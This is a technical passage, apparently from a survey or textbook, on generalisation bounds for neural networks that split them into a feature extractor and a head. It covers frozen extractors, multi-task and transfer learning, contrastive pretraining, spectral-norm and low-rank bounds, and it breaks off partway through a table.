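The smaller figure holds only if the extractor doesn't depend on these 50,000 images, because the finite bound requires a set of networks chosen independently of the sample. Suppose instead that an extractor stores every training image and outputs ten features. For a stored image, it outputs a 1 at the position of the correct label and zeros elsewhere. For any other image, it outputs ten zeros. The head outputs these features unchanged as its scores. The training error is zero, but on new images all ten scores are equal, so the network always picks the same class and is wrong 90% of the time. The gap between test and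 training error is therefore 0.9, even though there was only one head to choose from.

Splitting the data restores the guarantee. If we train the extractor on 25,000 images and the head on the other 25,000, the bound for the head on the second half is 0.54, but the extractor learns from half as many images. The frozen-extractor bound is therefore most useful when the extractor was pretrained on other data.

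The principle also applies when the trained part isn't a head. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) left a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, unchanged and searched only for a prompt, the instruction that accompanies each input, to detect hate speech in online comments. Their PAC-Bayes bound replaces $\ln|\mathcal F|$ with the prompt's description length, which is its negative log-probability under a language model. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a log-probability of $-17.4$, a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. With 160 examples, the bound on its error was 46.8%. A search for training accuracy alone found a much longer prompt with a training error of 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1% and its bound was about 95%, even when recalculated for 160 examples.

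A coin flip has an error of 50%, so the better of these bounds is barely informative. It also depends on a hint about the task, which Madras and colleagues wrote by hand and gave the language model before it scored the prompt. If the hint were fitted to data instead, the bound would have to exclude those examples from its training loss or account for their influence. The comments are public and may have been in Gemini's training data, which raises a similar doubt about the model itself.

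### One extractor for many tasks

Few extractors are free, but many tasks can share the cost of one. Suppose that $T$ tasks use the same extractor, that each has its own head, and that each has $n$ labelled examples. The networks now involve one choice from $\Phi$ and $T$ choices from $\mathcal H$, while the sample has grown to $nT$ examples. The union bound limits the gap, averaged over the tasks, to

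$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Phi|+T\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2nT}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Phi|}{2nT}+\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|}{2n}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2nT}}.$$

The bound divides the extractor's complexity by the number of samples in all tasks combined, but it divides the head's complexity by the number in a single task. With the ResNet-20 figures and 50,000 images per task, the bound falls from 7.7 for one task to 2.5 for ten, 0.86 for a hundred and 0.45 for a thousand. Adding more tasks can't bring it below 0.38, the bound for the head alone.

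*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) proves a version for infinite classes. Jonathan Baxter's earlier analysis (2000) used covering numbers, which add logarithmic factors to the bound. Maurer and colleagues avoid these factors by using Gaussian complexity, which replaces the random signs in Rademacher complexity with standard normal variables. The proof needs normal variables because its lemma for comparing random processes has no counterpart for random signs.

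Their main tool is a chain rule. For each extractor, write down the list of all the features it produces on the sample, and let $Y$ be the set of these lists. Let $G(Y)=\mathbb E\sup_{y\in Y}\langle g,y\rangle$, where $g$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Then, for any fixed list $y_0$ in $Y$,

$$G(\mathcal H(Y))\le c_1L_h\,G(Y)+c_2\,D(Y)\,Q(\mathcal H)+G(\mathcal H(y_0)).$$

The first term is the extractor's complexity multiplied by the head's Lipschitz constant, as in the composition rule. The middle term accounts for variation in the features. In it, $D(Y)$ is the largest distance between two lists of features, and $Q(\mathcal H)$ measures how well the heads can match noise using only the difference between two lists, relative to the distance between them. The last term is the complexity of the heads on one frozen extractor.

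For linear heads with weights of length at most $L_h$, the result takes a simple form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every extractor and every set of heads, the average gap is at most

$$c_1L_h\,\mathfrak G_{nT}(\Phi)+\frac{c_2L_hR}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{9\ln(2/\delta)}{2nT}},$$

where $\mathfrak G_{nT}(\Phi)=G(Y)/(nT)$ and $R$ is the largest root-mean-square length of the features on the sample that any extractor in $\Phi$ can give. For many classes $\mathfrak G_{nT}$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nT}$, so adding tasks removes the first term and leaves the second. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ don't depend on the problem, but their values are unspecified, so the theorem gives rates of decrease and no numerical guarantee.

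Tripuraneni and colleagues replace this chain rule with one that is easier to apply, because every term is an ordinary Gaussian complexity:

$$\mathfrak G(\mathcal H^{T}\circ\Phi)\le\frac{4D}{(nT)^2}+128\ln(nT)\Big[L_h\,\mathfrak G_{nT}(\Phi)+\max_{\varphi}\,\mathfrak G_n(\mathcal H_\varphi)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal H^T$ stands for a choice of $T$ heads and $D$ for the largest distance between the outputs of two networks. The constants are now explicit, but the factor in front of the bracket is almost 2,000 for a hundred tasks with 50,000 images each. Both forms of the bound are probably vacuous for real networks.

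### Numerical guarantees for several tasks

Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, return to description length and obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deep multi-task networks. Their basic theorem is the finite bound above with codes in place of counts. If $b_0$ bits describe what the tasks share and $b_1$ bits describe everything specific to the $T$ tasks, the average gap is at most

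$$\sqrt{\frac{(b_0+b_1)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2nT}}.$$

Restricting the weights of the network for task $j$ to the form $\theta_j=\theta_0+Q\alpha_j$ makes the codes short. The vector $\theta_0$ is a random starting point. The matrix $Q$ has $k$ columns, all learned from the pooled data, and $\alpha_j$ consists of $k$ numbers learned from task $j$. Each column of $Q$ is a fixed random matrix multiplied by a vector of $l$ learned numbers, so the $T$ networks need only $lk+Tk$ learned numbers in total.

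Zakerinia and colleagues measured how many numbers are needed to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training, both when each task is trained separately and when the tasks are trained jointly. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the theorem to these counts, with 32 bits per number and $\delta=0.05$. "Products" is a set of text classification tasks.

| Data | Tasks × examples | Numbers per task, separate | Numbers per task, joint | Gap bound, separate | Gap bound, joint |
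|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | 30 × 2,000 | 400 | 32 | 1.49 | 0.42 |
| MNIST, labels permuted | 30 × 2,000 | 300 | 167 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, split | 100 × 453 | 200 | 12 | 2.21 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100, split | 100 × 450 | 1,500 | 36 | 6.08 | 0.94 |
| Products | 60 × 2,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The training error must be added to these figures. On CIFAR-100, where the target accuracy was only 40%, the total at 32 bits would almost certainly be vacuous. Zakerinia and colleagues shorten the codes further by compressing the weights, and also prove a tighter bound for small training errors. If the training error on the shuffled MNIST tasks were zero, that bound would limit the expected error to 0.30 instead of 0.42, even without the compression.

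The MNIST tasks with permuted labels gained least from joint training, which is surprising because they differ only in which label each digit gets. They could share the entire extractor and even the head, up to the order of its outputs. Describing a permutation of ten labels takes 22 bits, but the method used 50 numbers per task, or 1,600 bits, because it spreads what is specific to each task over all the layers. A conventional split between extractor and head would have given a much shorter description here. Zakerinia and colleagues acknowledge that a design based on knowledge of how the tasks are related could lower their counts.

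### New tasks and task diversity

The multi-task bounds so far apply to the tasks that supplied the data. People usually use a pretrained extractor for a new task, and the guarantee then depends on how that task relates to the old ones.

Maurer and colleagues assume that all tasks, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution over tasks. The extractor's term then shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{nT}$, so more examples per task don't reduce it. They explain this with an extreme case in which every example in a task is the same labelled point. One example is then enough to learn everything about a task, and predicting a new task amounts to learning from $T$ examples.

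In their experiments, each task was to decide on which side of a plane a point in 50 dimensions lies, and all the planes depended on the same two or five unknown directions. A jointly learned extractor beat separate training when there were many tasks with few examples each. Giving the extractor too few features (two when the truth was five) did much more harm than giving it too many. In the bound, the head's term is $\sqrt{K/d}$ times the usual bound for separate learning, where $K$ is the number of shared features and $d$ the effective dimension of the data, so joint learning isn't worth the effort if $K$ is close to $d$. The theory reproduced the pattern of the experiments, but only on a scale that ran up to $10^{11}$ tasks and with $d=10^5$.

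Other theorems replace the random draw of tasks with a condition that the old tasks cover whatever the new one needs. The most general is that of Tripuraneni and colleagues. Training has two stages. The first chooses an extractor $\hat\varphi$ and $T$ heads that minimise the training loss on the old tasks. The second freezes $\hat\varphi$ and chooses a head $\hat h_0$ that minimises the training loss on $m$ examples of the new task. The assumptions are as follows:

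- The inputs have the same distribution in every task.
- A true extractor $\varphi^*\in\Phi$ and true heads $h_0^*,h_1^*,\dots,h_T^*\in\mathcal H$ determine the distribution of the labels.
- The loss lies between $-B$ and $B$ and has Lipschitz constant $L_\ell$ in the prediction, the heads have Lipschitz constant at most $L_h$, and the networks' outputs are at most $D$ in size.
- The old tasks are $(\nu,\epsilon)$-diverse, in a sense defined below.

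Let $L_j$ be the expected loss on task $j$, with $j=0$ for the new task. Let $\bar{\mathfrak G}_n(\mathcal H)$ be the largest Gaussian complexity of the heads on any features that an extractor in $\Phi$ can produce from $n$ inputs. Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the excess loss $L_0(\hat h_0\circ\hat\varphi)-L_0(h_0^*\circ\varphi^*)$ is at most a universal constant times

$$\begin{aligned}&L_\ell\ln(nT)\,\frac{L_h\,\mathfrak G_{nT}(\Phi)+\bar{\mathfrak G}_n(\mathcal H)}{\nu}+L_\ell\,\bar{\mathfrak G}_m(\mathcal H)+\frac{L_\ell D}{\nu(nT)^2}\\&\qquad+B\left[\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}\right]+\epsilon.\end{aligned}$$

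For classes with finitely many parameters, the Gaussian complexity on $N$ examples is typically about $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $C$ measures the size of the class. If we drop constants and logarithms, the leading terms are

$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{C(\Phi)+T\,C(\mathcal H)}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)}{m}}.$$

Learning the new task alone would give a bound of $\sqrt{(C(\Phi)+C(\mathcal H))/m}$. With enough old data, the number of new examples needed depends only on the head. The theorem doesn't require the head to be the simpler part. In one application, the extractor only projects the input onto a single direction, while the head can be any increasing function with Lipschitz constant 1 and values between 0 and 1.

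The diversity condition compares two ways of measuring how much a wrong extractor $\varphi'$ costs. The first is the average extra loss on the old tasks if each gets the best head for $\varphi'$:

$$\bar d(\varphi')=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^T\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}L_j(h\circ\varphi')-L_j(h_j^*\circ\varphi^*)\Big].$$

The second, $d(\varphi')$, is the extra loss of $\varphi'$, again with its best head, on the worst new task whose true head lies in a set $\mathcal H_0$. The old tasks are $(\nu,\epsilon)$-diverse if $d(\varphi')\le\bar d(\varphi')/\nu+\epsilon$ for every $\varphi'\in\Phi$, so an extractor that does well on the old tasks also does well on a new one.

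Suppose the true extractor outputs two uncorrelated features, shape and colour, each with variance 1. The heads are linear with weights of length 1, and the loss is the squared error. If every old task depends on shape alone, an extractor that ignores colour has $\bar d=0$. It has $d=1$ on a new task that depends on colour, so no positive $\nu$ satisfies the condition with $\epsilon=0$. If one old task in a hundred depends on colour instead, $\bar d=0.01$, so $\nu$ is at most 0.01 and the extractor's term in the bound grows a hundredfold.

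For $K$ such features, the best possible $\nu$ is $1/K$, because the squared weights of each head sum to 1 and have to cover all $K$ directions. The condition also requires at least $K$ tasks. Treating the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as ten yes-or-no tasks covers at most ten directions, which is too few if the true extractor has 512 independent features.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, state the condition directly for linear heads. Put the true heads of the old tasks side by side in a matrix with $K$ rows and $T$ columns. Its smallest singular value must be at least a constant times $\sqrt{T/K}$, so that no direction in feature space gets much less than its share. For squared loss, the excess loss on a typical new task is then of order

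$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{C(\Phi)}{nT}+\frac{K}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. Because there is no square root, the bound falls faster than that of Tripuraneni and colleagues. If the extractor is a linear map from $d$ inputs to $K$ features, $C(\Phi)$ is about $dK$. With $d=1{,}000$, $K=10$, a hundred old tasks with 10,000 examples each, and 100 new examples, the bracket is $0.01+0.1$. The corresponding rate without the old tasks, $d/m$, is 10. However, the theorem for linear extractors also requires $n$ to be well above $d$, so each old task must have enough data to be learned on its own. Only the new task can have few examples.

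Du and colleagues also treat ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width, where they penalise the weights instead of limiting the number of features. The diversity conditions of both papers are hard to check in practice because they depend on the true extractor and heads, which are unknown. The assumption of equal input distributions can also fail. For example, Tripuraneni and colleagues cite a success of transfer learning in which networks pretrained on ImageNet were used on retinal photographs, which are very different from ImageNet's everyday photographs. For linear extractors, Du and colleagues relax this assumption and require only that the old inputs vary enough in every direction in which the new ones vary.

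### Pre-training without labels

Many extractors now come from unlabelled data. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining*, study training tasks such as filling in the hidden parts of an image. During pre-training, a temporary decoder turns the features into the missing content. A head trained on $n$ labelled examples then replaces the decoder. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess loss of the final network is at most

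$$c\,E_{\rm pre}^{\,\beta}+4L_\ell\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H_{\hat\varphi})+4B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+4B\,\Delta+E_{\rm best}.$$

The extractor's complexity enters only through $E_{\rm pre}$, the excess loss on the pre-training task, which more unlabelled data can reduce. Of the two complexities, only that of the heads on the pre-trained extractor $\hat\varphi$ affects how much labelled data is needed. The constants $c$ and $\beta$ serve as the measure of task diversity, describing how far success on the pre-training task carries over to the labelled task. $E_{\rm best}$ is the excess loss that remains when the ideal extractor for the pre-training task is combined with the best head for that extractor.

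The remaining quantity, $\Delta$, is the total variation distance between the distributions of the labelled inputs and the pre-training inputs. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Since $B$ is the largest possible loss, the bound becomes vacuous once $\Delta$ exceeds 1/4. This happens when pre-training uses masked images, with large blank patches, and the later task uses complete images. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart, so $\Delta$ is close to 1.

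Contrastive learning needs no decoder. It trains the extractor to give similar features to related inputs and different features to unrelated ones. For an input $x$, a related input $x^+$ and $k$ unrelated inputs $x_1^-,\dots,x_k^-$, a common loss is

$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^k\exp\big(-\varphi(x)^\top(\varphi(x^+)-\varphi(x_i^-))\big)\Big).$$

*Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds on a 2019 framework that links the contrastive loss to a later classification task. The framework assumes that related inputs are drawn independently from the same hidden class and that the later task uses these classes. The head is a mean classifier, whose weights for each class are the average features of that class. A low expected contrastive loss then guarantees a low expected classification loss, so nearly all of the complexity lies in the extractor.

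The original bound on the gap in contrastive loss was of order $k\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features, $n$ training tuples and $k$ unrelated inputs per tuple. Practitioners find that many unrelated inputs help, and one system used 65,536. With that many, the bound would need over four billion tuples per feature to be informative. Lei and colleagues reduce the dependence on $k$ to a logarithm. They use the fact that the loss changes by at most $\varepsilon$, not $k\varepsilon$, when each of the $k$ comparisons changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, or $d/n$ when the achievable loss is close to zero.

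The composition rule reappears inside the contrastive loss, with the features themselves as the head. If every feature vector has length at most $R$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $z$

$$|\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(z)-\varphi'(x)^\top\varphi'(z)|\le R\,\|\varphi(z)-\varphi'(z)\|+R\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi'(x)\|.$$

Each feature vector acts as a linear head for the other, with Lipschitz constant at most $R$. The only built-in limit on $R$ in a deep network grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms, which also measures the extractor's sensitivity. Nong, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning*, therefore first obtain a bound with the square of that product. They then remove one of the two factors by replacing the built-in limit on $R$ with one checked on the training data and counting every tuple that breaks the new limit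 as an error.

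## Norm-based bounds layer by layer

The best-known bound for ordinary classifiers also depends on the product of spectral norms. Bartlett and colleagues derived this bound by applying the composition rule at every layer rather than at a single split between layers. It has a term for each layer, so the layers can be grouped into extractor and head afterwards.

### The spectral-norm margin bound

Take a network with $J$ weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_J$, ReLUs between them and no offsets, where $A_J$ is the head. Before seeing the data, fix a margin threshold $\gamma$, a reference matrix $M_j$ for each layer, and limits $s_j$ and $b_j$ such that

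$$\|A_j\|_2\le s_j,\qquad \|(A_j-M_j)^\top\|_{2,1}\le b_j.$$

The second quantity is the layer's distance from its reference. Because of the transpose, it adds up the lengths of the rows, one for each output of the layer. Let $B$ be the largest length of an input and $w$ the largest width of any layer, counting the input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network within these limits satisfies

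$$P(\text{wrong class})\le\hat R_\gamma+\frac8n+\frac{72\,B\ln(2w)\ln n}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,C+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

$$C=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^J s_j\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^J (b_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the fraction of training images with a margin of at most $\gamma$. Apart from logarithms, four times as much data halves the complexity term, and so does doubling the threshold. The product is the usual limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the sum records how far each layer has moved, relative to its spectral norm.

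The odd exponents come from sharing out the permitted error. The logarithm of one layer's covering number grows like $(b_j/\varepsilon_j)^2$, and the later layers magnify the error $\varepsilon_j$ by their spectral norms. If layer $j$ gets a share $\alpha_j$ of the total error, the logarithms add up to a multiple of

$$\Big(\prod_j s_j\Big)^2\sum_j\frac{(b_j/s_j)^2}{\alpha_j^2}.$$

The best shares are proportional to $(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}$, which turns the sum into $\big(\sum_j(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}\big)^3$. The bound contains its square root.

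Now write $a_\varphi$ for the part of the sum that belongs to the extractor's layers and $a_h$ for the head's part. Since

$$(a_\varphi+a_h)^{3/2}\le\sqrt2\,\big(a_\varphi^{3/2}+a_h^{3/2}\big),$$

the bound charges each part separately, up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. But both charges include the product over all layers, so a larger spectral norm in the head makes movement in the extractor more expensive. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound: if the product is the only thing limited, the Rademacher complexity of the class really does grow in proportion to it. Their lower bound doesn't contain the sum, so the sum may be partly an artefact of the proof.

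### A frozen extractor

For the reference matrices, Bartlett and colleagues suggest zero for AlexNet and the identity for a residual network. Pre-trained weights are also allowed if the pre-training used other data. An extractor that stays at those weights has $b_j=0$ in every layer, its part of the sum vanishes, and with a single-layer head

$$C=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^J s_j\Big)\frac{b_J}{s_J}=b_J\prod_{j<J}s_j.$$

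The head's spectral norm cancels, but the extractor's spectral norms stay. Consider an invented network with two extractor layers and a head:

| Layer | Spectral norm $s_j$ | Distance $b_j$ | $(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor, first | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Extractor, second | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Head | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If all three layers are trained, $C=8\times9^{3/2}=216$. If the extractor stays at its reference, $C=8$. Suppose there are 50,000 inputs of length 1, no layer is wider than 512, and $\gamma=1$. The complexity term is about $24.1\,C$, which gives 5,216 for the trained network and 193 for the frozen one. Freezing the extractor makes this term 27 times smaller, but the bound is still vacuous because 193 is far above 1, the maximum possible error rate.

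The remaining term is still larger than necessary. Doubling the spectral norms of both frozen layers would raise $C$ from 8 to 32, even if the features of actual images stayed the same. The product of these norms is used only to bound the length of the features, and for a frozen extractor we can treat the features as the inputs of a one-layer network. If their length is at most 1.5, instead of the 4 that the spectral norms allow, the term falls from 193 to 72.

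To let the limits $s_j$ and $b_j$ depend on the trained network, Bartlett and colleagues take a union bound over a grid of limits, which adds $1/J$ to every measured distance. Even a layer that has not moved therefore contributes to the bound. Someone who decides in advance to freeze the extractor can set its distances to zero and avoid this addition.

A good reference matters more as networks get deeper. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) points out that $b_j/s_j$ is never below 1 when the reference is zero, so $C$ is at least $J^{3/2}$ times the product. Even with a product of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound becomes vacuous beyond $n^{1/3}$ layers, or about 37 layers for 50,000 examples. The ratio can fall below 1 for layers that stay at or near a pre-trained reference.

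### A separate norm for the head

The head's distance $b_J$ sums over one row per class. If there are $K$ classes, the reference is zero and each row has length $a$, then $b_J = Ka$. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and $a=1$, the frozen-extractor bound therefore includes a factor of 1,000.

Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, reduce this by measuring the head differently from the other layers. The margin changes by at most twice the largest change in any single score. A cover of the heads therefore only has to get each score right to within a given error, and errors in different classes needn't add up. With $v$ for the length of the head's longest row, their complexity for a fully connected network is

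$$J\,v\prod_{j<J}\|A_j\|_2\left(\sum_{j<J}\Big(\frac{\|(A_j-M_j)^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_j\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}+\Big(\frac{\|A_J\|_F}{v}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

With a frozen extractor this becomes $J\,\|A_J\|_F\prod_{j<J}\|A_j\|_2$. The Frobenius norm of the head is $\sqrt K\,a$, or 31.6 for ImageNet, instead of 1,000. If training keeps the Frobenius norm below a constant, the number of classes affects the bound only through logarithms. Ledent and colleagues argue that no bound with the same rate in $n$ can be much tighter, because such a bound would give good guarantees to classifiers trained on fewer examples than there are classes.

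However, this version also has a factor of $J$. For a network with 50 layers the head's charge would be about 1,580, which is worse than before. Their theorem for convolutional networks has no such factor, and its special case of one convolutional layer and a linear head gives an especially clear split. Let

- $B_0$ be the largest length of an input patch, the part of an image that a filter reads at one position,
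- $d_\varphi$ be the distance of the filters from their reference in the (2,1) norm,
- $d_h$ be the distance of the head from its reference in the Frobenius norm,
- $R$ be a limit on the length of the features of the training images, and
- $q$ be the number of positions left after pooling.

The complexity $C$ then satisfies

$$C^{2/3}=\left[B_0\,d_\varphi\max\Big(\frac1R,\frac{\sqrt q\,v}{\gamma}\Big)\right]^{2/3}+\left[\frac{R\,d_h}{\gamma}\right]^{2/3}.$$

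The extractor's term contains the head's sensitivity $v$, and the head's term contains the length of the features, as in the composition rule. The alternative $1/R$ accounts for the risk that a new image has features much longer than any in the training sample. If training leaves the extractor unchanged, its term is zero and $C=R\,d_h/\gamma$, which contains no spectral norms. In deeper networks, measured lengths replace the product of spectral norms below each layer, but the product above it remains.

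This theorem also gives less weight to the repetition of convolutional filters. If a layer applies a filter at 1,024 positions of an image, the filter appears as 1,024 rows in the layer's matrix, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues counts its length 1,024 times. Ledent and colleagues count it once and multiply by $\sqrt q$, which is at most 32 here.

Ledent and colleagues also compare their bound with one by Philip Long and Hanie Sedghi, in which the product of spectral norms appears only inside a logarithm. But that bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, even if training hardly changes the weights. Ledent and colleagues explain that the proof can put either the norms or the parameter count inside the logarithm, but not both. Their bound is better suited to a pre-trained extractor that is barely adjusted, while Long and Sedghi's suits a deep extractor that is heavily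 trained.

### Removing the depth of the network

Golowich and colleagues ask whether depth has to appear in a bound. They consider a network that projects the input onto one direction and then passes the result through a chain of single ReLUs, each with its own weight. One ReLU with a suitable weight vector can compute the same function regardless of the chain's length, so a good bound should depend only on the product of the norms.

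Earlier bounds of this type removed the layers one at a time, and each removal cost a factor of 2. Golowich and colleagues apply the argument to the exponential of the complexity and take the logarithm at the end, so that the factors of 2 add up instead of multiplying. For a network with one output, the Rademacher complexity is at most

$$\frac{B\big(\sqrt{2J\ln2}+1\big)}{\sqrt n}\prod_{j=1}^J\|A_j\|_F.$$

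With 18 layers, the factor in brackets is 6.0, where the older method gave $2^{18}=262{,}144$.

They then remove even the $\sqrt J$. Let $F$ be the product of the Frobenius norms and $\Gamma$ a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. Up to constants and logarithms, the complexity is at most

$$B\,F\,\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt{\ln(F/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\;\sqrt{\frac Jn}\right\}.$$

The proof itself splits the network in two. If $F/\Gamma$ is bounded and there are many layers, at least one layer must have nearly equal Frobenius and spectral norms, which means it is close to a matrix of rank one. Because a rank-one layer passes on only a single number, the network is approximately a shallow extractor with one feature, followed by a head that is a Lipschitz function of one variable. Functions of one variable with a given Lipschitz constant form a class of limited complexity, however many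 layers compute them.

The second result adds little for realistic networks. With 50,000 examples, the first expression is smaller only if the network has more than about $224\ln(F/\Gamma)$ layers, or roughly 1,000 if $F/\Gamma=100$. A typical layer in such a network would have a Frobenius norm only 0.5% above its spectral norm, whereas the Frobenius norm of the $512\times512$ identity matrix is 22.6 times its spectral norm. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption quite restrictive in practice, since the bound grows like $2^J$ even when the layers' Frobenius norms are only 2. The bound also has no reference matrices, so freezing the extractor doesn't reduce it.

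Spectral norms alone can't replace the Frobenius norms here. Golowich and colleagues show that if only the spectral norms of the layers are bounded, the complexity of the class of networks can grow with the square root of the width.

### Layers of low rank

Trained weight matrices often have a few large singular values and many small ones. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use this to build a bound that lies between counting parameters and measuring norms. For an index $p$ between 0 and 2, they measure a matrix $Z$ with singular values $\sigma_i$ by

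$$\|Z\|_{\mathrm{sc},p}^p=\sum_i\sigma_i^p.$$

The sum of a matrix's singular values, each raised to the power $p$, approaches the rank as $p$ approaches 0. A matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 500 of 0.0001 has rank 510, but with $p=1/2$ the sum is only 15.

The proof splits each weight matrix at a threshold. The part with the large singular values has low rank, so few parameters describe it. What remains has a small Frobenius norm, so a norm-based cover handles it cheaply. Balancing the two gives a bound of order $\sqrt{(J/n)\sum_jt_j}$, apart from some smaller terms, with

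$$t_j=\Big(B\prod_i\|A_i\|_2\Big)^{\frac{2p_j}{p_j+2}}\left(\frac{\|A_j-M_j\|_{\mathrm{sc},p_j}^{p_j}}{\|A_j\|_2^{p_j}}\right)^{\frac{2}{p_j+2}}(w_j+w_{j-1})^{1+\frac{p_j}{p_j+2}},$$

where $w_{j-1}$ and $w_j$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of layer $j$. Each layer has its own index, and one can choose the indices after training.

At $p_j=0$ the product of spectral norms drops out, except in logarithms, and the layer's term becomes the rank of $A_j-M_j$ times $w_j+w_{j-1}$. The head's size then doesn't affect the extractor's terms. With pre-trained weights as the reference, a frozen layer's term is zero. If a layer is 512 units wide and fine-tuning changes it by a rank-8 update, its term is $8\times1{,}024=8{,}192$, compared with 262,144 weights. For networks trained from scratch, Ledent, Alves and Lei recommend a reference of zero, because the trained matrix itself tends to have low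 rank.

Some theory supports that tendency. In a network of $J$ layers without ReLUs, minimising the sum of squared weights while computing a fixed matrix $A$ is equivalent to minimising $\|A\|_{\mathrm{sc},p}^p$ with $p=2/J$. For 18 layers, $p$ is about 0.11, so weight decay acts almost like a penalty on rank.

For 18 layers of width 512 and rank 10, the number of examples required is of order $512\times10\times18^2\approx1.7$ million, against 85 million without the low rank. The reduction is large, but the requirement still far exceeds the 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-10.

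*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) also uses low rank, but imposes it from the start. It writes every $m_1\times m_2$ weight matrix as a product of two thin factors with $r$ columns each and trains a probability distribution over these factors. The complexity term of its PAC-Bayes bound then scales like $\sqrt{r(m_1+m_2)}$ instead of $\sqrt{m_1m_2}$. For a $512\times512$ matrix and $r=15$, this is about 124 instead of 512.

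### Distance from initialisation in shallow networks

For networks with one hidden layer, a norm-based bound has recently dropped below 1 on real images. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, use the random starting weights as the reference. Let $u_j$ be the input weights of hidden unit $j$, $u_j^0$ their starting values and $v_{kj}$ the head's weight from that unit to class $k$. Their path norm is

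$$\kappa=\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|v_{kj}|\,\|u_j-u_j^0\|.$$

It charges a hidden unit for moving only to the extent that the head uses it. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the bound on the generalisation gap is, up to logarithms and a term for the failure probability,

$$\frac{\|V\|_F}{n}\Big(K\sum_{i,j}\max(0,x_i^\top u_j^0)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa\,\|X\|_F}{n},$$

where $V$ is the head's weight matrix, $K$ the number of outputs and $\|X\|_F^2$ the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. The first term is the cost of a head on the untrained extractor. The second is the cost of training the extractor. Lei and Xie measure the head by its full norm because, in trained networks, its distance from initialisation is nearly as large anyway.

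The path norm is at most $\sqrt K\,\|U-U^0\|_F\|V\|_F$, where $U$ and $U^0$ are the trained and initial weights of the hidden layer, and it can be far smaller. For example, with $2^{18}$ hidden units, one output and equal head weights, the path norm is 512 times smaller than the product of Frobenius norms if only one hidden unit's weights have changed. The reduction is largest when the change is concentrated in a few units or in units with small head weights.

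In the experiments, the networks distinguished handwritten ones from sevens (13,007 images) or aeroplanes from cars (10,000 images from CIFAR-10). The hidden layer had between 64 and 262,144 units for the digits, and up to 131,072 for the photographs. The largest network had about 268 million weights. With all constants included, the bound stayed below 1 at every width, and Lei and Xie report that none of the other bounds they computed did. But with two classes, a bound above 0.5 would not guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

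Deep networks have no comparable result. A hidden unit in a shallow network always receives the same input from a given image, so a bound can count its movement separately. In a deep network, moving one layer changes the inputs of every later layer, and limiting these effects usually brings the product of norms back into the bound. Ledent, Alves and Lei describe the earlier norm-based bounds as vacuous by large margins, and note that the non-vacuous ones for practical architectures rely on extra steps such as compressing the network. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the product for fully connected networks by tracking the spectrum of the features at each layer, and reports rates that can be exponentially better than those of norm products. This removes an important obstacle, but a bound with a better rate can still exceed 1.

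### Norms that grow with the training set

Even a bound with the right form can fail if the norms in it depend on $n$. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different numbers of MNIST digits. They trained on one image at a time and stopped when 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. The table gives the growth rates they measured and what these imply for ten times as much data.

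| Quantity | Growth with $n$ | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | falls by 63% |
| Distance from initialisation | at least $n^{0.4}$ | grows 2.5 times |
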